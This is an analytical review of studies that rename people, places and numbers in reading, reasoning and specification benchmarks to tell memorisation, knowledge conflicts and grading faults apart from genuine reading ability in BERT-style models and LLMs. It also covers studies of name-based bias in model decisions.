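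The results by entity type are also less clear than the paper suggests. Its abstract describes people as a major difficulty, but BERT scored 80.08% when the researchers renamed everything except people, compared with 80.61% when they left only organisations unchanged and 80.17% when they left only locations unchanged. Leaving only cities unchanged gave 78.54%, which is lower than the 79.29% for renaming everything. These are again overall scores, so gains on unanswerable questions may have hidden losses on the others.

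### Training models to handle new names

Based on SpanBERT's results, Yan and colleagues thought that more training on predicting hidden names might help. They continued SpanBERT's pretraining for 8,000 steps on Wikipedia and books, the same kind of text as before, and then fine-tuned it as usual. In the version that worked best, half of the masking steps hid a whole named entity and the rest hid ordinary spans.

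This raised EM from 51.9% to 55.5% on TriviaQA with random strings, and from 57.9% to 59.3% on SearchQA with database names. SQuAD scores fell from 84.9% to 84.3% with database names. Some of the gains were not statistically significant.

The researchers also continued pretraining with BERT's original method of hiding single tokens, to test whether entity masking matters or any extra pretraining would help. This lowered the TriviaQA score with random strings to 48.1%, so entity masking seems to help with very strange names. With database names, however, the single-token method raised EM from 63.1% to 64.1%, more than a third of the gain from entity masking.

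*A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2023) compared this remedy with others on the same TriviaQA test, using SpanBERT throughout.

| Training | Original names | Database names |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.1 | 63.1 |
| Special marks in place of entities | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| Extra pretraining with entity masking | 79.6 | 65.9 |
| Fine-tuning on substituted answers | 76.4 | 70.8 |
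| Fine-tuning with altered name vectors | 77.0 | 72.2 |

Removing the names altogether didn't help, since a model needs at least the entity's type, such as person or city. Replacing answers in the training data with random entities of the same type helped much more, but lowered performance on the original questions by 2.7 points.

Wang and colleagues propose the last method. During training, it finds the three nearest neighbours of a name's vector and replaces that vector with a random point in the region between them. At test time, it uses the centre of the region. The vector for "Bill Gates" then becomes a point between those for Bill Gates, Steve Jobs and Jeff Bezos, which keeps the information that he is a person, and perhaps a businessman, but weakens the link to Microsoft. The researchers combined this method with answer substitution, so most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning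 may come from the substitution.

The two best methods recovered about half of the 16 points that SpanBERT had lost. This suggests that many of the renamed questions remained answerable and that ordinary training was at fault. But the gain could also come from a shortcut. In training data with substituted answers, the correct answer is often the one name that doesn't belong in the passage. A model could learn to pick that name, which would also work on the renamed test, just as a model trained on AddSent can learn to ignore the last sentence of a passage. A test that also renames the wrong candidates in each passage would show whether a model relies on this shortcut.

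### Could implausible passages explain the drop?

Renaming can produce passages that no informed reader would believe. One of the TriviaQA examples mentions "The 1942 Battle of El Alamein in Egypt", and the question is which country the battle took place in. If Egypt becomes Peru, the expected answer is "Peru", which is easy to find in the passage but false. The illustration of EntSwap in Siro and Ajayi's paper changes a sentence about the Normans, who gave their name to Normandy in France, into one about the Aremu, who gave theirs to "Nairobi, to a region in Nigeria". Nairobi is in Kenya, and the new names don't resemble each other as "Normans" and "Normandy" do. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a newer dataset of substituted names, lists the same problem among its limitations, giving the example of a city outside the United States inserted into "born in [City], Illinois".

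A model might get such questions wrong because the text contradicts facts it learned in training, which is a different fault from being unable to read a new name. The results for places fit this explanation. Replacing one person's name with another's usually contradicts nothing else in the passage, but a new city's real location can conflict with what the passage says.

Random strings serve as a control because they have no real location. "Xqpltr, Egypt" doesn't put a known city in the wrong country. If contradictions were the main problem, models should do better with random strings than with real names from a database. They did worse, and on TriviaQA BERT's score was only half as high. This doesn't prove that contradictions are harmless, since random strings are also much harder to recognise as names, which could outweigh any benefit from avoiding false facts.

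The results for people are stronger evidence because random combinations of US first and last names rarely belong to anyone well known, and a phrase like "British writer Carl Jennings" is believable. BERT still lost 18.5 points on TriviaQA with such names, compared with 23.0 when the test also included organisations and places. The two figures come from different versions of the experiment, but they suggest that most of the loss would remain if every passage were plausible.

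The SQuAD results support the same conclusion. The program moved cities to the wrong countries in SQuAD as it had in TriviaQA, but BERT lost only 2.4 points on SQuAD with database names. Implausible text therefore isn't enough to confuse a fine-tuned model. It may still do more harm to a model that has learned to rely on its memory, as models trained on TriviaQA have, according to the distant-supervision hypothesis.

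Tighidet and colleagues found that large language models also lose accuracy when the new names have to obey rules that keep a document consistent. For fine-tuned models, a more direct test would replace Cairo with either another Egyptian city or an about equally obscure city in another country. Any difference between the two scores would then measure the effect of putting a city in the wrong country.

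## Replacing the names and numbers in a document: results for large language models

Renaming only the answer to a question can make the text inconsistent, for example by putting a city in the wrong country. A template lets a tester change the names and numbers together and keep the text consistent. To make one, a person replaces these details with blanks, writes down how the blanks depend on each other, and gives the answer as a formula. A program can then fill in the blanks many times and calculate the correct answer each time.

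GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2025) has 100 templates for short arithmetic problems in which the names and numbers can be replaced. An invented example is "[Name] buys [x] boxes of [y] pencils and gives away [z] pencils. How many are left?" The answer is always x × y − z. When the numbers change, a model can't reuse an answer it memorised from a published version of the problem, but the steps to the solution stay the same.

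MemoReason, from September 2026, applies the method to documents such as pages of history, which can have dozens of blanks, compared with four in a pencil problem. In these documents, a single changed date may contradict several other sentences.

### How MemoReason builds a document

Tighidet and colleagues chose 100 short texts, mostly the introductions of Wikipedia articles on famous subjects such as Toyota and the Apollo programme, because most LLMs have probably trained on them. They marked every name, number and date that a program could replace, and gave each a type, such as person, company or award. The documents average between 14 and 58 such items, depending on the theme. They then wrote the rules that the replacements must satisfy.

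One of their examples is a sentence about "fourteen casualties", of whom 9 are injured and 5 dead. If a program drew each number separately, it might write that there were sixteen casualties, 11 injured and 8 dead. These numbers don't add up, so a question about the total would have two defensible answers. The template therefore includes a rule:

total = injured + dead

The program also keeps the numbers in the same order of size and close to their original values. It passes all these conditions to a solver, which looks for whole numbers that satisfy them. If the solver picks 11 injured and 6 dead, the total must be 17.

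MemoReason uses three kinds of question about each document, grouped by how the replacement affects the answer. The questions below are invented to fit the example.

| Question | Original answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many more people were injured than died? | 4 | 5 |
| Did more people die than were injured? | No | No |
| How many of the injured were children? | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined |

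Each kind of question comes in four types: finding a stated fact, arithmetic, reasoning about time, and other inference. This gives 12 questions for each document and its ten invented versions.

The new names are made up. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed them, and the researchers rejected any that turned up on Wikipedia or in a web search. The names also had to be pronounceable, which makes them much more natural than the random strings in Yan's test, though they are stranger than its database names. Related names still match, such as a country's name and the adjective for its people. Annotators also softened phrases that would identify the original, such as "the greatest sprinter".

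In one invented document, the country of Velanthor is liberated in 1938, a short-lived Tessarine Commonwealth follows, and Tarvien Molquesp forms the current system of government in 1949. The question is how many years passed between the liberation and the new system, and the answer is 11. The original is recognisably the article on France. France was liberated in 1944, and Charles de Gaulle founded the Fifth Republic 14 years later, in 1958, so a model that answered 14 would be using memorised facts instead of the document.

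Claude Opus 4.6 also drafted the markings, rules and questions. Fifteen people spent about 200 hours checking them and corrected almost half of the question-and-answer pairs. A later audit found another 15 faulty questions, which the researchers fixed before releasing the benchmark.

### What nine models lost

The prompt told the models to use only the document, to answer briefly without explanation, and to say so if the document didn't determine the answer. An LLM judge reviewed every reply that didn't match the expected answer exactly. The judge agreed with a person on all 200 examples used to check it.

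The first two columns of figures show percentage accuracy on all questions. The other columns show the change in percentage points on the three types of reasoning question, and leave out questions that only ask for a stated fact.

| Model | Real documents | Invented documents | Answer changes | Answer stays the same | Answer not in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67 | 92.30 | −7.8 | −1.7 | −1.9 |
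| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.67 | 90.28 | −8.0 | +0.4 | −2.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.75 | 88.80 | −6.6 | −1.6 | −1.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.75 | 87.65 | −7.0 | −3.3 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 89.08 | 86.34 | −6.5 | −4.2 | +1.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.25 | 85.91 | −6.5 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.92 | 75.61 | −8.1 | −3.2 | −5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.25 | 76.88 | −6.6 | +1.5 | −0.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.25 | 66.42 | −7.8 | −6.0 | +4.2 |

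When the answer changed, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower on reasoning questions, and every drop was statistically significant. When the answer stayed the same, only three models had a significant drop (OLMo 3 Instruct, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3.5 35B). On questions without an answer in the text, scores rose in some cases and fell in others. Tighidet and colleagues see a slight hint that models guess more readily when the subject is familiar, but the evidence is weak.

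Stronger models did not lose fewer points. Claude and OLMo 3 Instruct, the best and worst models in the table, both lost 7.8 points on reasoning questions with changed answers. The losses might be similar partly because the replacement spoiled some questions, which would lower every model's score.

For eight of the nine models, scores fell most on inference questions, by 8.1 to 15.7 points when the answer changed. The 15.7-point drop quoted in the paper's abstract is one model's result on 100 questions, with a 95% interval of 6.5 to 24.8 points. Scores on arithmetic questions fell by 1.4 to 7.2 points. The researchers suggest that arithmetic follows a few standard patterns that models have been trained on heavily, while inference questions vary more.

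Even on questions that asked for a stated fact, the models lost between 1.9 and 9.3 points when the answer changed, and the drop was significant for six of them. BERT lost 2.4 points on SQuAD with database names. MemoReason replaces nearly everything and uses famous subjects, so the two results can't be compared closely. Still, LLMs are not obviously less sensitive to new names than a fine-tuned model with good training data.

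Replacement also turned some wrong answers into right ones. When Claude answered the real version of a question correctly, it got 5.5% of the invented versions wrong. When it answered an invented version correctly, it got the real one wrong 2.1% of the time. The first figure was higher for all nine models, and the difference was significant for seven.

The gap stayed at about 3 points for two models at higher temperatures, so it did not depend on running the models at temperature zero. It also had no clear link with how often the original names occurred in the training data of OLMo 3 Think, the only model checked for this. If anything, documents with more common names lost slightly less (a correlation of −0.10, with an interval that includes zero). But nearly all the documents are about famous subjects, so this check couldn't compare famous names with obscure ones.

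### Names and numbers separately

Tighidet and colleagues replaced only the names in one set of documents and only the numbers and dates in another, to find out which replacements lower accuracy. They tested three models on the 400 questions whose answers stay the same. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Original | New numbers and dates | New names | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 58.25 | 57.65 | 54.47 | 53.65 |
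| OLMo 3 7B Think | 74.50 | 73.75 | 73.17 | 71.70 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 86.50 | 82.05 | 84.77 | 82.55 |

New names significantly lowered OLMo 3 Instruct's score, and new numbers significantly lowered Qwen's. Neither change alone had a clear effect on OLMo 3 Think. The results therefore don't show that names or numbers matter more in general. The smaller effects in the table may be real but too small for the test to detect.

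The paper doesn't give the same comparison for questions whose answers change, where the losses are larger. But it reports the number of wrong answers the models gave on these questions with everything replaced and with only the numbers and dates replaced. Each count is out of 1,000.

| Model | What was replaced | Arithmetic | Time | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Numbers and dates | 139 | 70 | 98 |
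| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Everything | 102 | 87 | 136 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | Numbers and dates | 328 | 303 | 194 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | Everything | 305 | 186 | 254 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | Numbers and dates | 358 | 298 | 198 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | Everything | 344 | 336 | 314 |

All three models made fewer inference errors when the real names remained, partly because some answers are names, which then don't change. But all three made slightly more arithmetic errors. Qwen made far more errors on questions about time when real names appeared with false dates (303) than when the whole document was invented (186). A real name may lead the model to recall the real date, which could interfere with its answer. This effect may be specific to Qwen, since the counts have no confidence intervals and OLMo 3 Think did better on questions about time when the real names remained.

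### Half-invented documents

A partly altered document mixes real facts with false ones, for example by giving a real company an invented founder. This creates a knowledge conflict, a disagreement between the text and the facts a model stored during training. A fully invented document causes much less conflict, because a model has no stored facts about an invented name such as Velanthor.

Tighidet and colleagues tested whether seven models do worst on documents that mix original and new items, as they should if conflicts are especially harmful. They replaced between 10% and 90% of the items, chosen at random within the rules. Accuracy fell as the share of new items approached half. For six of the models, it was lowest when 50–80% of the items were new, then rose slightly as more were replaced. Claude's lowest accuracy was 91.88%, with 80% of the items replaced, slightly below its score on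 fully invented documents.

The pattern fits the idea that conflicts cause some of the errors. But the recoveries were only 0.42 to 0.87 points, and the researchers did not show that they were larger than chance would produce. Most of the loss remained when everything was invented and there was little left to contradict.

### Whether reasoning closes the gap

Reasoning before answering made models more accurate on both kinds of document, but it didn't narrow the gap between the two scores. OLMo 3 comes in a version that answers directly (Instruct) and one trained to reason first (Think). On reasoning questions, the Think version scored 15.0 points higher with real documents and 12.6 points higher with invented ones. The two versions were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

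GPT-OSS 20B allows a cleaner comparison because the same model can run at three levels of effort. Its main results come from the lowest level.

| Reasoning effort | Real documents | Invented documents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.75% | 87.65% | 3.10 |
| Medium | 94.25% | 89.90% | 4.35 |
| High | 92.67% | 88.31% | 4.36 |

Raising reasoning effort from low to medium removed 38% of the errors on real documents but 18% of those on invented ones. High effort was worse than medium on both. The changes in the gap between real and invented documents were not statistically significant, so extra reasoning may not have widened it, but there is no sign that it helped close it.

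### Do models repeat the fact they remember?

One explanation for the losses is that models skip the reasoning and give a memorized answer. If so, many of the wrong answers should match the real world, such as 14 for Velanthor. Tighidet and colleagues call this the strong parametric shortcut hypothesis, after parametric knowledge, the facts a model stores in its parameters. They report that such answers occur at a rate of 1.0% to 3.2% on reasoning questions, and conclude that direct recall is not the main cause of failure.

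According to the paper's appendix, these percentages are averages over questions, and a question the model never got wrong counts as zero. The published figures fit this definition but not a simple share of all wrong answers. An accurate model makes no errors on many questions, so its rate can be low even if a fair number of its errors are remembered facts.

Claude's rate of 2.0% over 300 questions means that on about six of them, every wrong answer was the real-world one. Claude gave 325 wrong answers to the invented versions of all 300 questions. If each of the six went wrong in only one of its ten versions, about 2% of Claude's wrong answers repeated the real fact. If each went wrong in all ten, about 19% did. The same calculation gives upper limits between 3% and 15% for the other models. The researchers' conclusion still holds, because most errors were something else even at the upper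 limits, but recall could be several times more common than the reported rates suggest.

Unfamiliar names might also have kept models from recalling anything. To check this, the researchers looked at documents with the real names and new numbers, where the names could still prompt recall. The rates for four models were similar, between 2.0% and 3.2%. Familiar names could still help or mislead a model during its reasoning without the remembered fact appearing as the final answer.

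### Renaming the characters of a television drama

Kang, Gong and colleagues (October 2026) renamed the characters in a well-known story without changing the correct answers. Their paper, *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, tests how LLMs interpret scenes from the Chinese drama *Empresses in the Palace*, where characters insult each other politely. In one scene, a consort congratulates a rival on becoming pregnant within "just a handful of days". The emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the compliment implies that the child isn't his. The multiple-choice questions ask what a speaker really means, what a particular listener concludes, or whether a remark is sincerely polite.

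The researchers made two sets of pseudonyms and applied each consistently to names, nicknames and titles that contain a name. They kept ranks, family relationships and dialogue the same. Two LLMs checked the altered scenes for consistency without seeing the correct answers. The researchers dropped 17 questions that depended on a name or that they couldn't repair, leaving 508 questions from 170 scenes. The tested models answered without extended reasoning.

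| Model | Original names | First set of new names | Second set | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 67.91% | 58.07% | 58.27% | −9.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on this drama | 63.39% | 64.17% | 63.98% | +0.69 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.81% | 56.69% | 59.84% | −3.54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.50% | 52.36% | 52.95% | −3.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.22% | 32.09% | 32.87% | −3.74 |

Four of the five models did worse with new names. The paper gives no confidence intervals for this test, but Qwen3.8-Max lost about 50 correct answers with each set of names, which is hard to attribute to chance. The other three models that did worse lost about 19 on average. That could be chance if around a hundred answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. DeepSeek's loss was also much smaller with the second set of names than with the first.

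Qwen3.8-Max was six points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro with the original names, but the two were level with new names, so Qwen3.8-Max's lead seems to have come from what it had learned about these characters. That knowledge is fine to use when discussing the series, but it means the original score overstates how well the model would interpret the same conversation between strangers.

The model that Kang and colleagues trained kept its accuracy. This is surprising because its training examples came from the same drama, with the same characters, so it could have learned which of them are usually hostile. The examples set out the evidence in a scene before giving the answer, which may have taught the model to rely on the dialogue instead.

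Some of these models are newer than any in MemoReason, but the test left out the two best models on the full benchmark, GPT-6 Astra (73.5%) and Gemini 3.7 Flash (72.3%). Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model in MemoReason, scored 58.9% on that benchmark. The strongest current models may therefore have larger or smaller losses than those found in either test.

### Invented words in logic puzzles

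In both of these tests, new names keep the model from using what it knows about the original people and places. A logic puzzle about made-up facts depends little on such knowledge, so it comes closer to testing the effect of unfamiliar names alone. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) generates puzzles in which general rules have exceptions. For example, a model is told that a property belongs to a whole category, then receives new facts one at a time and has to say after each whether a particular object still has the property.

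The puzzles normally use nonsense words such as "viatud" and "romsan". For comparison, the researchers gave seven models the same puzzles with real objects, such as a concert guitar and a mandolin. The table shows the seven models' average scores.

| Type of puzzle | Questions | Nonsense names | Real names | Range of changes with real names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of general rules | 385 | 57.8% | 56.7% | −4.4 to +1.8 |
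| Single line of categories | 86 | 78.2% | 77.4% | −7.0 to +13.9 |
| Branching categories | 1,072 | 68.8% | 79.8% | +2.1 to +24.2 |

Sadhu and colleagues conclude that real names neither help nor harm reliably, and that the unfamiliar names in their benchmark don't explain its results. The first two rows support this, but in the third, every model did better with real names, by 11 points on average, and this set has more than twice as many questions as the other two combined. The researchers say these gains are not significant. Questions from the same puzzle are related, so the 1,072 questions provide less evidence than 1,072 independent ones would, but a gain in all seven models is too consistent to dismiss as no effect.

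A branching puzzle has several categories side by side, and a fact about one must not affect the others. Real names may make it easier for a model to keep the branches apart, because it has already learned, for example, how a guitar differs from a mandolin. Nonsense words have only the meaning the puzzle gives them.

The differences in design may explain why the three tests gave different results for names. MemoReason removes stored facts and also fills the text with strange words, while the drama test removes the model's associations with the characters and keeps the plot. Results on the first two kinds of DERELAB puzzle suggest that strange words alone do little harm in a simple structure, but results on the third suggest that they can do a lot of harm when a model has to distinguish many things, as in a MemoReason document with dozens of invented names.

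### Names that signal nationality or group

A new name can also change what a model infers about a person. Several studies swap names to test whether a model treats people differently when only their apparent background differs.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, gave 11 LLMs short cases to decide, such as whether to interview a job applicant or approve a loan. Changing markers of identity, for example from "James Smith" to "Jamal Washington", altered 2.2% of decisions on average. Changing the source of a claim, such as from a Harvard study to one from a community college, altered 5.8%. Trivial edits to punctuation or single words altered about 5%, so the effect of names was no larger than the noise. But this measure counts changed decisions and ignores their direction. If the few changes caused by names all went against the same group, the model would be biased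 despite the low rate. The study also used only about 100 name swaps per model, too few to detect a small bias.

In *Obscured but Not Erased*, Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025) replaced nationalities with typical first names in questions designed to invite stereotypes. In one question, an Indian family and an Iraqi family are each selling a home, and the model has to say which home is hard to sell because it smells. The text doesn't give this information, so the correct answer is "unknown". In the altered version, the families are Santhosh's and Hussein's.

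All six models answered such questions slightly more accurately with names than with nationalities. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 95.0% to 96.6%, and that of Claude Haiku, the weakest, from 38.1% to 40.6%. Their wrong answers also followed the stereotype less often. On a scale where 0 means no leaning towards the stereotype and 1 means always choosing it, Claude Haiku's score fell from 0.29 to 0.09. These are older models, and the improvement doesn't necessarily mean they treat people more fairly when given names. A first name is a weaker clue than a stated nationality, and many names are common in several countries, so the models may not have connected every name with the intended group.

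Models can also prefer some names when there is no right answer. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked small LLMs which of two first names better fitted a sentence such as "_ just celebrated a 45th birthday". The models tended to choose names associated with women and with people born in the 1980s rather than the 2010s. The order of the names mattered more than gender or birth decade, and the odds of choosing the first name were 2.5 to 22 times the odds of choosing the second. The test measures associations rather than mistakes. For example, a name that was popular in the 1980s is a sensible guess for someone turning 45.

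## What a drop after renaming does and does not show

A model that loses accuracy when names change may have been relying on something that the renaming removed or spoiled. This could be a memorised answer, in which case the original score was misleading, or ordinary knowledge about a famous person, which human readers use too. The model may also have read the new text correctly and lost marks because the test was faulty. The table lists six explanations and the results we would expect from each.

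| Explanation | Expected results |
|---|---|
| Loss of useful background knowledge | Losses occur mainly on subjects the model knows, even when the new names are familiar |
| Recall of a memorised answer | Wrong answers repeat the original answer |
| Earlier exposure to the benchmark | Losses are larger on questions the model has trained on than on new ones |
| Difficulty with unfamiliar names | Losses grow as the names get stranger, even on new questions |
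| Knowledge conflict | Losses are largest when the text contradicts known facts, and smaller when everything in it is invented |
| Faults in the test | People fail too, or the loss shrinks under better grading |

Recall of a fact is easy to confuse with exposure to a benchmark question about it. A model can give 1944 as the year France was liberated even if its training data contained no benchmark question about the liberation.

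### Faults in the test

*ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, October 2026) showed that grading alone can produce most of a drop after renaming. The benchmark uses TLA+, a language in which engineers describe how a system is allowed to behave. A program called a model checker explores every state the system can reach and tests whether the system has the required properties. In each task, a language model reads a description in English and writes the specification. The researchers replaced the author's chosen names in each specification with random names of the same length, and kept the 111 tasks for which the model checker accepted the renamed version.

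The trouble came from a file that lists the properties for the checker to test. One task describes a barrier at which processes wait for each other, and its file lists properties called TypeOK and BarrierProperty. The description mentions neither name, but a model might guess them, since TypeOK is standard in TLA+. After renaming, the file lists Octvcq and Bvwcdylhaazalut, which a model can't guess, so a correct specification fails. In 78 of the 111 tasks, the file lists at least one name that the description doesn't mention.

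Bisharat's team then graded the same answers by behaviour, ignoring the names in the file and checking whether the model's specification and the reference allow the same things. This method accepted all 90 renamed reference specifications and rejected all 105 that the researchers had deliberately broken. The table shows the share of correct answers under both methods.

| Tasks | Grading | Claude Opus 4.8, original names | Claude Opus 4.8, new names | GPT-5, original names | GPT-5, new names |
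|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 111 | By name | 28.3% | 18.2% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| 78 with a hidden name | By name | 11.3% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| 33 with every name stated | By name | 68.5% | 61.2% | – | – |
| 90 that both methods cover | By name | 31.8% | 21.3% | – | – |
| The same 90 | By behaviour | 38.4% | 35.3% | 10.9% | 10.9% |

Opus lost 10.4 points on the 90 tasks when graded by name and 3.1 when graded by behaviour. The 95% interval for the smaller loss runs from −0.9 to 7.3 points, so the new names may have had no effect on Opus's behaviour score or may have lowered it by several points.

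Grading by name may also have rewarded memory. To pass any task with a hidden name, Opus had to supply a name that the description didn't give. Some were easy to guess, but only 77 of the 333 hidden names follow TLA+ conventions. Opus may have remembered others from published specifications.

Renaming also introduces faults into reading tests. Yan and colleagues checked a sample of altered TriviaQA examples and found that their program had replaced the answer's name correctly throughout the passage in 86.7% of those about people, and in 96.7% of those about organisations and of those about places. If every failure had made a question unanswerable, these faults could explain about 13 of the 19 points that BERT lost on people's names. But a missed mention often does no harm, and the faults can't explain the further 25 points that BERT lost with random strings across all entity types.

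### The cost of new names without memory

A single drop can't show how much is memory and how much is difficulty with new names, because nobody outside the companies knows what Opus and GPT-5 trained on. Bisharat and colleagues therefore created the exposure themselves. They split the tasks into two halves and fine-tuned one copy of a model on each half, so that one copy had seen any given task and the other hadn't. The effect of memory is then:

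memory effect = loss on tasks seen in training − loss on tasks not seen

They did this with two open models and graded the answers by behaviour. Losses are in percentage points. The figures for seen tasks can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Loss on seen tasks | Loss on unseen tasks | Memory effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 8.2 | 4.9 | 3.3 (−0.2 to 7.3) |
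| Gemma 4 31B | 4.9 | 1.3 | 3.6 (−0.9 to 8.2) |

Neither memory effect is clearly different from zero, but correctness is a crude measure when most answers fail. The researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the reference specification. Training on a task raised this probability, and renaming removed about half of the gain. In Qwen, part of the gain disappeared even for keywords and symbols that the renaming did not change. So the models did retain information about the tasks, and the old names helped them use it.

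Qwen's loss on unseen tasks is the most useful result for interpreting other renaming tests, because it suggests that new names can lower a score even when the model has no memory of the task. With long random names, Qwen still lost 9.8 points on the 43 tasks where no answer reached the length limit, so answers running past the limit do not fully explain the loss.

However, the paper's claim that memory plays no part in this loss is too strong. "Unseen" only means that a task was absent from the fine-tuning data. The specifications come from public repositories, so they may have been in Qwen's pretraining data. Both copies were also trained on 292 other specifications with ordinary names, which may have made random names more unfamiliar to them. Gemma's loss of 1.3 points could be due to chance.

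### Exposure to the benchmark

In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested whether having seen the questions in training explains how well models handle damaged text, such as sentences without nouns. A model that recognises a damaged question from training should lose less on it, whereas in a renaming test, it should lose more.

They looked for signs of exposure in three ways:

- They hid a word and asked a model to supply it. The model was right 43–70% of the time on tasks with paired sentences, but often because the word also appeared in the other sentence. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23–35%, and no benchmark stood out.
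- They measured how probable a model found the rarest words in each item. One model, OLMo 3 32B, found parts of ANLI unusually predictable, probably because it knew the Wikipedia passages they came from. Another model showed no such pattern.
- They searched a public collection of OLMo's training text for sequences of 13 words from the benchmarks. They found premises from 71–72% of items in the first two rounds of ANLI, but only 21% in MNLI. Long hypotheses rarely turned up from either.

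Models kept much more of their performance on damaged MNLI items than on damaged ANLI items, although the models had more exposure to ANLI's source text. Within each benchmark, items with premises in the training text did no better than the rest. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a statistically reliable difference, some in each direction, and about four would be expected by chance.

These searches miss paraphrased copies, and the team had no access to most models' training data. New questions avoid both problems. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took sentences from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two LLMs that they weren't testing wrote most of the hypotheses, and fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers. This left 168 items in MNLI's style, 148 without its usual cues, and 52 pairs whose sentences come from different versions of the same Wikipedia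 article.

The models could not have memorised either of the first two sets, so exposure can't explain why missing nouns reduced their performance less on the set in MNLI's style. They kept 50–75% of their above-chance performance on that set, compared with 37–57% on the one without the cues. The cues are the likelier reason, though the two sets also differ in other ways, such as the length of the hypotheses.

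These experiments deleted and shuffled words but did not rename anything, so they don't rule out exposure as a cause of losses after renaming. They do show that a benchmark's age and fame are poor evidence that models have memorised it.

### Recalling the old answer

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) altered passages to conflict with what a model remembers, to see when it would answer from memory instead of from the text. For the question of whom the US fought in the First World War, the original passage says that the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917. A program changes "Germany" to "Taiwan", so a model that still answers "Germany" has used its memory.

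The program can choose the new name in four ways. For a passage in which Saint Peter guards the gates of heaven, the replacements include:

- another name for the same person, such as Simon Peter, which creates no conflict
- an answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as the fashion designer Mary Quant
- a person with a chosen level of popularity on Wikipedia, such as John Wayne
- an answer of the wrong type, such as the United Nations

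The researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly before the change. They then counted how often it gave the original answer (p_o) and the substitute (p_s), and calculated a memorisation ratio:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

If a model gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times, the ratio is 20/70, or 29%. The 30 other answers are not counted, so a model with a low ratio can still fail often. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) adds that a low ratio may only mean that the model never knew the original answer.

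The main model was T5, which writes its answer instead of selecting a span. After fine-tuning on Natural Questions, it had these ratios when the new answers came from the same dataset:

| Test questions | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|
| Training questions | 29.5% |
| New questions with answers that appeared in training | 27.1% |
| New questions with answers that did not appear in training | 1.5% |
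| NewsQA, a different dataset | 9.3% |

T5 therefore mostly recalled answers from its fine-tuning data. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) used more realistic substitutes and also found less memorisation when the original answer had not appeared in fine-tuning.

Larger versions of T5 relied more on memory. On questions with familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. It also rose when Longpre and colleagues trained T5 on less relevant passages. This supports the idea that BERT did badly on renamed TriviaQA questions because many of its training passages lacked the evidence. When the researchers added altered passages to the training data, the ratio fell below 3% on all four sets of questions. Accuracy on unaltered questions whose answers were new to the model rose from 32.9% to 40.0%.

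Recall explains much less of the drop in other cases. An extractive model such as BERT can't give the old name once the program has removed every mention of it from the passage. LLMs can still give the old name from memory, but Tighidet and colleagues found that they rarely did so on MemoReason.

### Answers that match neither name

After renaming, models often gave neither the old answer nor the new one. An extractive RoBERTa model did so on at least 15% of the questions it had answered correctly before the change, and on 27% of them for NewsQA. This shows that renaming can cause errors even when a model can only copy its answer from the passage, and so cannot repeat a memorized name that the passage no longer contains.

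Some of these answers weren't really wrong. One altered passage says that Abby graduated from Canberra and earned a master's degree from Georgia State. When asked where Abby went to college, T5 answered "georgia state university", which is also correct. The researchers read 40 such answers by T5. About a quarter were another correct answer or a variant of the new name, and nearly half did not appear in the passage.

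The changes made some questions absurd. One altered passage gave the meaning of the restaurant name El Pollo Loco ("The Crazy Chicken") as "Chile", and T5 answered "the oiled bird". When the researchers checked the passages, people found the expected answer in 82% of those where it had been replaced with another of the same type, compared with 91% of the originals, so faults in the altered passages could explain some of the failures.

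Replacing a name with another name for the same person is a useful control, because the passage stays true. T5 still answered with neither the original name nor the replacement at least 15% of the time. But when the researchers read 40 of these answers, 40% were variants of the original name that were marked wrong under exact-match scoring. So the true failure rate is lower than measured, though probably not zero.

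### Conflicts between the text and known facts

When a text contradicts what a model has memorised, the model's response depends very much on how convincing the text is. A passage with one name swapped may still contain many details that point to the old answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts the results of Longpre's team with a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues, in which models followed the text 96% of the time when it was written as a fluent argument for the new answer. It also cites a study in which models read 50–100 passages per question and repeated memorised answers less than 3.6% of the time. Tests that swap one name in one passage therefore probably overstate how often models reject a well-written text that contradicts what they memorised.

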